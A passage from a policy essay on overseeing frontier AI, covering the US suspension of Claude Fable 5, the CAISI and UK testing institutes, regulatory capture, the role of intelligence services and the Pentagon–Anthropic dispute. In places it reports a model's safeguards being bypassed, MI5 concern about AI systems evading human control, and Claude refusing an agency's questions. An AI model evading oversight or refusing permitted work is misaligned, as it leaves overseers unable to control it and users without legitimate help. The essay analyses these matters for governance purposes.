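| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
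| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |

A fine that a company earns back in half an hour will not deter it if breaking the rule brings a product to market a day earlier. Publicity, lawsuits and nervous customers may be a stronger deterrent, but only if the violation becomes public.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and it can compel companies to hand over documents. It usually accuses companies of deceiving people or treating them unfairly, so it is better suited to acting on a false safety claim than on a danger that a company has described honestly.

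### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models this covers, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that its review scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing.

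Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in its US offices, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

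The letter relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits the order well. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also long advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export.

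Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related objection. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code, so it is a stretch to claim that Anthropic has released the technology to them. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of these answers, but export rules do not treat the mere possibility of access as a release. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

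It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found it exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said there had been no interagency review and none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter.

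Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models, as Cyber Security News (2026) reports. The department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to CMOtech, but warned that it would also block more harmless coding work.

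The episode changed what "voluntary" meant in the June order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished the review framework in August but showed it only to companies that might take part. Outsiders cannot know what standard the government is applying, or whether it is the same for every company.

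### Government testing institutes

The US government's main experts on frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. It has no legal power over developers, and nobody in government has to follow its advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the suspension, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. Kessler, however, named CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

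CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House would give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. Government salaries are a particular problem because people who can test these models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

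The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, so a developer could refuse it access or withdraw a model halfway through a test. Developers have still cooperated, and in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos they credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities. A good reputation can evidently gain an institute access, but it will help least with a company that has something to hide.

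CAISI has also struggled to stay independent of the government it serves. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes the removal to his previous work for Anthropic. His successor left within about three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November the center had a new name that included "Super Intelligence", no permanent head, and staff who reported to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

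CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. The move could give CAISI the influence it lacked in June. But the public has little reason to trust a favourable verdict from an institute that neither publishes its findings nor controls its own staff, even if its tests are excellent.

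### Who captures a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler set out a theory of how industries come to control their regulators. He claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Companies want these favours and can offer politicians votes and money in return.

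The public usually loses lobbying fights over regulation because its costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $1 and gives five companies $20 million each. Few citizens would spend a week fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford many lobbyists. Future people are at an even greater disadvantage because they cannot lobby at all.

In the 1930s, American railways wanted states to limit the weight of trucks. Stigler found that states with many farm trucks allowed heavier ones, as did states where railways carried goods over longer distances and faced less competition from trucks. The limits followed the strength of the interests on each side. This is persuasive about trucks, but it does not establish that regulators always serve the industry they regulate.

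The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that a politician who wants to stay in office will give something to consumers as well as to industry, because consumers also vote. Soon afterwards the US deregulated airlines and trucking, although many established companies wanted to keep the rules that protected them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. To establish capture, they wanted evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had intended and caused the shift. They also treated capture as a matter of degree, which a government can limit without abolishing the regulator.

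An AI company that captured a regulator might seek strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, as Stigler expected, or it might seek weak rules or none. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasise some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how they most often thought companies gained influence.

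| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures count opinions, and an expert's mention of lobbying doesn't show that it changed a law. A channel that few people notice could be the most effective. The sample of 17 is also tiny. Even if the experts had been chosen at random, seven mentions would be compatible with anything from about 18% to 67% of all experts holding that view. The study is useful for deciding what to investigate. Its entry on managing information deserves particular attention because regulators of frontier AI rely heavily on what developers tell them.

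The events around CAISI do not fit Stigler's theory well. The White House removed Burns because of his link to an AI company, and politicians stopped the centre from publishing. Putting a regulator under tighter political control to protect it from industry may only change who captures it. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would reduce the risk of industry capture, but would also rule out many of the people who know how the models work.

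### Supervisors inside the company

Banks face closer oversight than periodic inspections provide. Supervisors at a large bank read its internal reports, attend meetings and question staff year-round, with wide discretion over what to examine and how to respond. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, 2015) describes how this worked at the US Federal Reserve, which in 2014 had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. As well as reviewing the figures, supervisors asked managers how they had become comfortable with particular decisions.

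Peter Wills proposed copying this approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Under his proposal, supervisors could see much of what a company's own safety team sees, and could "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a model. They would mostly examine whether the company manages its risks properly, looking at the raw evidence when something seemed wrong, and would not have to wait for a release to do so.

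Someone in this position might have learned about OpenAI's message board in May 2026 and alerted the company's leaders, but she might also have missed it, because twenty people cannot read everything that thousands of staff and AI agents produce.

The cost would be modest. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six developers would take 120 people. At $400,000 each per year, including overheads, they would cost $48 million a year, nearly five times CAISI's budget but less than half of what Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. Bank regulators commonly charge banks for their supervision. If an AI regulator did the same, companies would pay for their own supervision but could not choose the supervisors or cut off their pay.

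Supervisors who work with a company every day may come to share its outlook. Wills suggests moving them between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised, and having other agencies review their work. He also recommends examining the same question at several companies at once, so that supervisors can see when one company is unusual. Rotation would again lose some expertise.

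Companies also talk more openly when supervisors promise confidentiality, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a supervisor is being patient with a company or has been captured by it. Another authority has to review the confidential record, or the public will learn how good the supervision was only after a disaster.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the Boeing 737 MAX

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 under this kind of supervision. Its assets had tripled in the two years to the end of 2021, to more than $211 billion. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more.

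Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review that April. It found that SVB had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors criticised the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and in May 2022 they criticised its risk management. In August 2022, they started preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

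Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that supervisors had underestimated the danger and not made the bank act quickly. Staff described pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The review came from the institution it criticised, and Barr favoured stricter rules. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, similarly found that supervisors had been slow to escalate.

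US law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's capital never fell that far before it failed. Accounting rules let the bank ignore losses on bonds it intended to hold until they matured, and by the end of 2022 these losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity. An automatic trigger for AI could fail in the same way if it relied on a measure that missed the main danger.

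A regulator's discretion needs deadlines. For example, a law could give a developer 90 days to fix a serious problem and then restrict the system automatically, unless the regulator published its reasons for waiting. This would stop delay from being the easiest choice, though it would not make the regulator right more often.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but under a long-standing system it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. There were about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw their work had just over 40 staff.

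In September 2020, a House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

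Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. But a representative who reported a problem might delay her own employer's product, and that employer paid her salary and decided whether to promote her. She needed either a different employer or someone at the FAA who could check her work against other evidence.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Like SVB's supervisors, it gave the company time, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months later. By then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger, so the delegation of checks cannot explain the whole failure.

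Frontier AI combines the difficulties of both cases. As at Boeing, developers' own employees carry out most of the safety testing. As at SVB, a company can grow or change much faster than its supervisors' procedures allow for. AI regulators also lack the long accident record and agreed measurements that aviation and banking regulators have, so they will more often have to act on evidence that the company can plausibly dispute.

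### The case against strong regulators

The best argument against a strong regulator is that its officials have a reason to delay products too much. An official who approves a dangerous product will face angry families and a hearing, but if she delays a good one, she will rarely meet the people it would have helped, since they may never know it could have helped them.

Peltzman's 1973 study of American drug regulation concluded that patients lost more than they gained from a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the law, but other researchers pointed out that it had already started falling and also fell in countries without the same law. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but officials do have an incentive to delay approval.

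Strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because a compliance department costs a start-up more in proportion to its revenue. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by placing its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. But a small company that built a very dangerous model would not face those duties, and this becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

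The most serious danger is that a government will abuse its power. Officials who can switch off any model can use that power to punish a company they dislike or demand that its systems serve them. For future generations, such abuse could be worse than weak regulation because it could lead to lock-in, a concentration of power that is very hard to undo.

But a government without a regulator can still intervene. The United States ruled out licensing AI models in its June order, yet ten days later it used a letter based on export law to withdraw a model worldwide. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear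 and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would restrict officials as well as companies, because officials would have to publish their criteria and defend their decisions in court.

Fair procedures protect better against abuse by a regulator than against excessive caution, because they do not make officials any bolder. A legislature could limit that caution by letting the regulator stop a model only for a short list of severe dangers, and by requiring it to allow the model if it cannot support its case by a fixed date.

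### The long term in regulators' mandates

None of these mandates lists future generations among the people the regulator must serve. The EU AI Act comes closest, with an introductory recital whose principles for trustworthy AI include "monitoring and assessing the long-term impacts on the individual, society and democracy". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties by themselves. The Act's binding rules require providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and preventing those would protect future generations too.

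SB 53 is narrower, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A regime that slowly used AI to make itself permanent might never cause such an incident. The June executive order covers only cybersecurity and national security. The UK institute began in 2023 with a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission would include slow changes if the institute chose to look for them, but it has no power to act on what it finds.

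Adding future generations to a regulator's mandate might achieve little if officials could satisfy it with a paragraph in an annual report. A narrower duty, closer to Thompson's idea of trusteeship, would be easier to enforce. Before allowing a frontier model's release, or deciding not to intervene, the regulator would have to state who, if anyone, could later reverse that step. The duty would matter most when a developer planned to publish a model's weights.

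## Intelligence and security services

In 2026 the US government gave its intelligence services a larger role in overseeing frontier AI. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models the government reviews. In October President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies, in charge of government-wide AI policy. These services have skills that civilian regulators lack, but they also want powerful AI for themselves.

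### Skills that civilian regulators lack

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which details are missing from public sources, and US law keeps those details secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Its specialists began examining the Claude models in 2024 and later helped build a filter for dangerous questions. Anthropic reported that in early tests the filter distinguished dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones 96% of the time. The agency relies on the same kind of vetted staff and secure rooms as spy services do.

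An overseer also has to protect what it learns. A regulator that holds a model's weights, or a list of ways to defeat its safeguards, is an obvious target for foreign spies. Intelligence services have long experience of guarding secrets, although they have suffered serious thefts and leaks.

Intelligence services may be most useful for what they know about foreign AI programmes. A civilian regulator can question only the companies in its jurisdiction, so it has no good way to check a developer's claim that it cannot slow down because a Chinese rival will not. An intelligence service might be able to check, and whether a pause makes sense could depend on what it finds.

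Military and intelligence staff also rehearse disasters that have never happened, such as a nuclear war. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed wargames on how artificial general intelligence could cause a national security crisis. Congress has already created a Pentagon committee on the future of AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires a report on the committee's findings by 31 January 2027, and the public will be able to read the unclassified part. But the section expires at the end of 2027, only eleven months after the report is due.

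Longer-term work has been hard to sustain. From 1997, US intelligence analysts published a report called *Global Trends* about every four years, and recent editions looked some 20 years ahead. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the group that wrote it.

### National advantage and secrecy

An intelligence service works for one country, but AI development will affect future generations in every country. This difference matters most when something that endangers everyone is useful to the service. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post, exploited it for more than five years before warning the company. By then somebody had stolen the tool the NSA used to exploit it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the tool to spread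 the WannaCry virus. The virus disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts.

An intelligence service that found a way around an AI model's safeguards would be tempted to keep it secret. Telling the developer would make everyone safer, but the service would lose a way to manipulate foreign users' systems.

Secrecy also makes errors hard to find. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the case came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose claims were false. Outsiders could not examine the evidence, and the mistake became undeniable only after an army had occupied and searched the country. Few intelligence judgments about an AI laboratory will be checked that thoroughly.

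The services are also customers. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and combat, while ruling out illegal surveillance. That same week, he asked developers to submit their best models for security testing (Washinmura, *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security*, 2026). Officials who want a model quickly have a reason to hope it passes the tests.

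### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.) Its chair is Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. He has been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor, but not an AI specialist, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

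The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. Ferguson's agency is investigating several frontier developers, and Hegseth and Michael's department buys AI and is fighting Anthropic in court.

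According to press reports, the group's charter gives it 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The group will also consider whether the law should make companies tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty could have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's reporting threshold.

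Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but this belief affects how an overseer weighs a delay. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident by one percentage point and raise the chance that a rival takes the lead by five. The pause is worthwhile only if losing the lead would be less than a fifth as bad as the accident. An American official may well think losing the lead would be worse than that. Someone born in 2150 would care more about whether the winner had left later generations able to change course than about which country had been first.

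At its first meeting in mid-October, the group adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas. These were cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The group also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December, its members met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates for carrying it out (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

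The group has no new legal powers, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. But its members hold considerable power in their other jobs. In the autumn, the Justice Department also set up a task force that acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. If the task force asks, federal prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

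In November Clayton also became acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent one, MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports. One person in charge of the intelligence agencies, the cyber office and the AI task force might connect a warning from abroad with an incident at an American company. But if Clayton misjudges a danger, all of them may act on his mistake, which could make several overseers little better than one.

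Since the 1970s, US law has been meant to keep foreign intelligence agencies out of domestic affairs. Clayton's new role also blurs that boundary, because he now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). By contrast, a bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would confine the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of his office, to intelligence on international terrorism.

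### British services

Britain has kept its intelligence and security services further from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department and can draw on the services' classified knowledge, but none of them runs it. MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence, have no power to license or stop a frontier model.

Their leaders have nevertheless spoken about advanced AI in public. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that his service was considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not predicting a film plot. In December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, which spies abroad, said that control over powerful technologies was passing from states to companies and sometimes to individuals.

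GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre was more specific in its May 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks up to 2027. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced software flaws within days, and the centre judged that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. Organisations can act on this forecast, and outsiders can check it later. But the assessment looked only two years ahead, and McCallum gave no details of what MI5 was doing about the longer-term risk.

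The British arrangement reduces the chance that the desire for a new weapon will influence a safety test. Its weakness is enforcement. If MI5 learned that a developer had lost control of a model, it could warn ministers and the police, but Britain has no frontier AI regulator for it to call.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for mass surveillance within the US or for fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down in early 2026.

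Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the department could have ended the contract and bought another model. The designation barred Anthropic from the department's contracts and restricted other contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it publicly. Because he relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

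| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | August | 25 September |
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require bad intent by the company? | Yes | No, by two judges to one |
| Did the government unlawfully punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won |

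The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to the government because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to help during an operation.

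The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any company that trains and updates its own models could be a supply-chain risk.

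The department had a reasonable argument. Voters elect governments, not AI companies, and a commander needs to know that her equipment will work. But a limit of "all lawful purposes" protects people only as well as the law does, and governments sometimes interpret surveillance law in secret. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret reading of a 2001 statute. In 2015 an appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection.

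In a filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a danger. Anthropic requested a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

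The dispute shows how buying an AI system can distort the judgment of a state that also oversees it. A safety inspector might welcome a model that refuses some dangerous requests, but the Pentagon used such refusals as evidence against Claude. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports Hegseth as saying that responsible AI for his department means AI that understands its mission is warfighting. Other developers can now see that they may lose more than one contract over a safeguard the department dislikes.

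Anthropic's two limits also matter for lock-in. Autonomous weapons could free a regime from relying on soldiers who might change sides, and mass surveillance could keep its opponents from organising unseen. This is a reason for firm limits on both, but a contract is a weak way to set them, because a company can change its terms or lose the business to a rival that sets no such limits. A law would bind every supplier and the government.

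Government purchasing can also improve oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that what governments require and buy will help decide which companies operate at scale, and on whose terms. The Pentagon could require independent audits as a condition of sale. The conflict of interest would be smaller if the buying agency could penalize a company only by taking its business elsewhere, and a separate body decided whether a model was dangerous.

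### Who oversees the services

The United States had little outside oversight of its intelligence agencies until the mid-1970s. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate reports of abuse. The committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The abuses had continued under presidents of both parties, and the committee blamed them mainly on a failure to apply the constitution's checks and balances to secret work.

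For almost 30 years, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of telegrams that entered, left or crossed the United States. People now tell chatbots things they would never have put in a telegram, so a secret arrangement between an intelligence service and a frontier AI developer could reveal far more. A service that also oversaw the developer would be in a strong position to ask for such an arrangement.

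Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and, in 1978, a special court to approve surveillance. These bodies can see secret material but often cannot discuss it publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

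The CIA has even spied on its overseers. In 2014 its own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the computer files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency's use of torture.

Party politics also affects these committees. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January, the committees that watch Clayton's agencies will therefore have chairs from the opposing party. These chairs will have more reason to look for failures, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

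The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to be less partisan, so no more than three of its five members may belong to one party. It had access to secret files and published what it could. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

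In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats. One seat was already empty, so this left a single Republican, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a district judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. Clayton's group lists civil liberties among its subjects, but it cannot replace the board because its members run some of the agencies the board was supposed to check.

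In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and can remove sensitive material from their reports, and ministers can withhold some information. The committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

Better access can change what the committee concludes. In 2007 it reported no evidence that British services had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they might face torture. In 2018, with stronger powers and many more documents, it found 28 cases in which the services had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations. It still ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved. In 2025 it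 warned that it might have to stop work for lack of money and staff.

Courts can also be misled. In a case about an informant, an MI5 officer told judges that the service had never confirmed the man's status to a BBC reporter, but the reporter had a recording that proved otherwise. In July 2025 the High Court criticised MI5's internal inquiries into the false evidence and ordered a new one. As with Hugging Face's account of the July break-in, the truth came out because someone outside the organisation had a separate record.

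### States watching one another

Foreign governments are outside every chain of command described so far, and they have a strong motive to monitor AI development. Analysts can use satellite images to spot large data centres under construction and estimate how much power they use. The images don't show what a company is training there, so spies would have to learn that from people, documents or stolen data.

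Wrong intelligence estimates can speed up a race. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, new satellite photographs had led US intelligence to cut its estimate to 10–25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the Americans had. By then, belief in a "missile gap" had helped justify a large American build-up. An exaggerated intelligence report about a Chinese laboratory could persuade American developers to drop their safeguards, and the intelligence service might keep the evidence secret, so that no one could challenge it.

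Inspectors who work for an international body can share more of what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and confirmed that the declared material was there. But in practice they went only where Iraq had declared material, and Iraq was working on enriching uranium in other buildings, some on the same site. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider access, and with the help of foreign intelligence they uncovered a secret programme that had employed thousands of people.

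The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. In March 2003 the inspectors were right about Iraq when US intelligence was wrong. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

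AI inspectors might track computer chips much as nuclear inspectors track nuclear material. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots by repeating parts of the training. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

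The calculation fails if the forbidden chips are in an undeclared building. Inspectors could check every chip on the list and find nothing, as they did at Tuwaitha. They would need sales records, satellite images or an informant to know where else to look. A finished model is even harder to track, because someone can copy it to a disk, and unlike uranium it leaves no traces in the soil.

The United States and China are far from such inspections. At their summit in September 2026, they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the White House statement uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement uses "AI".

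Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, and neither account mentions any way to check this.

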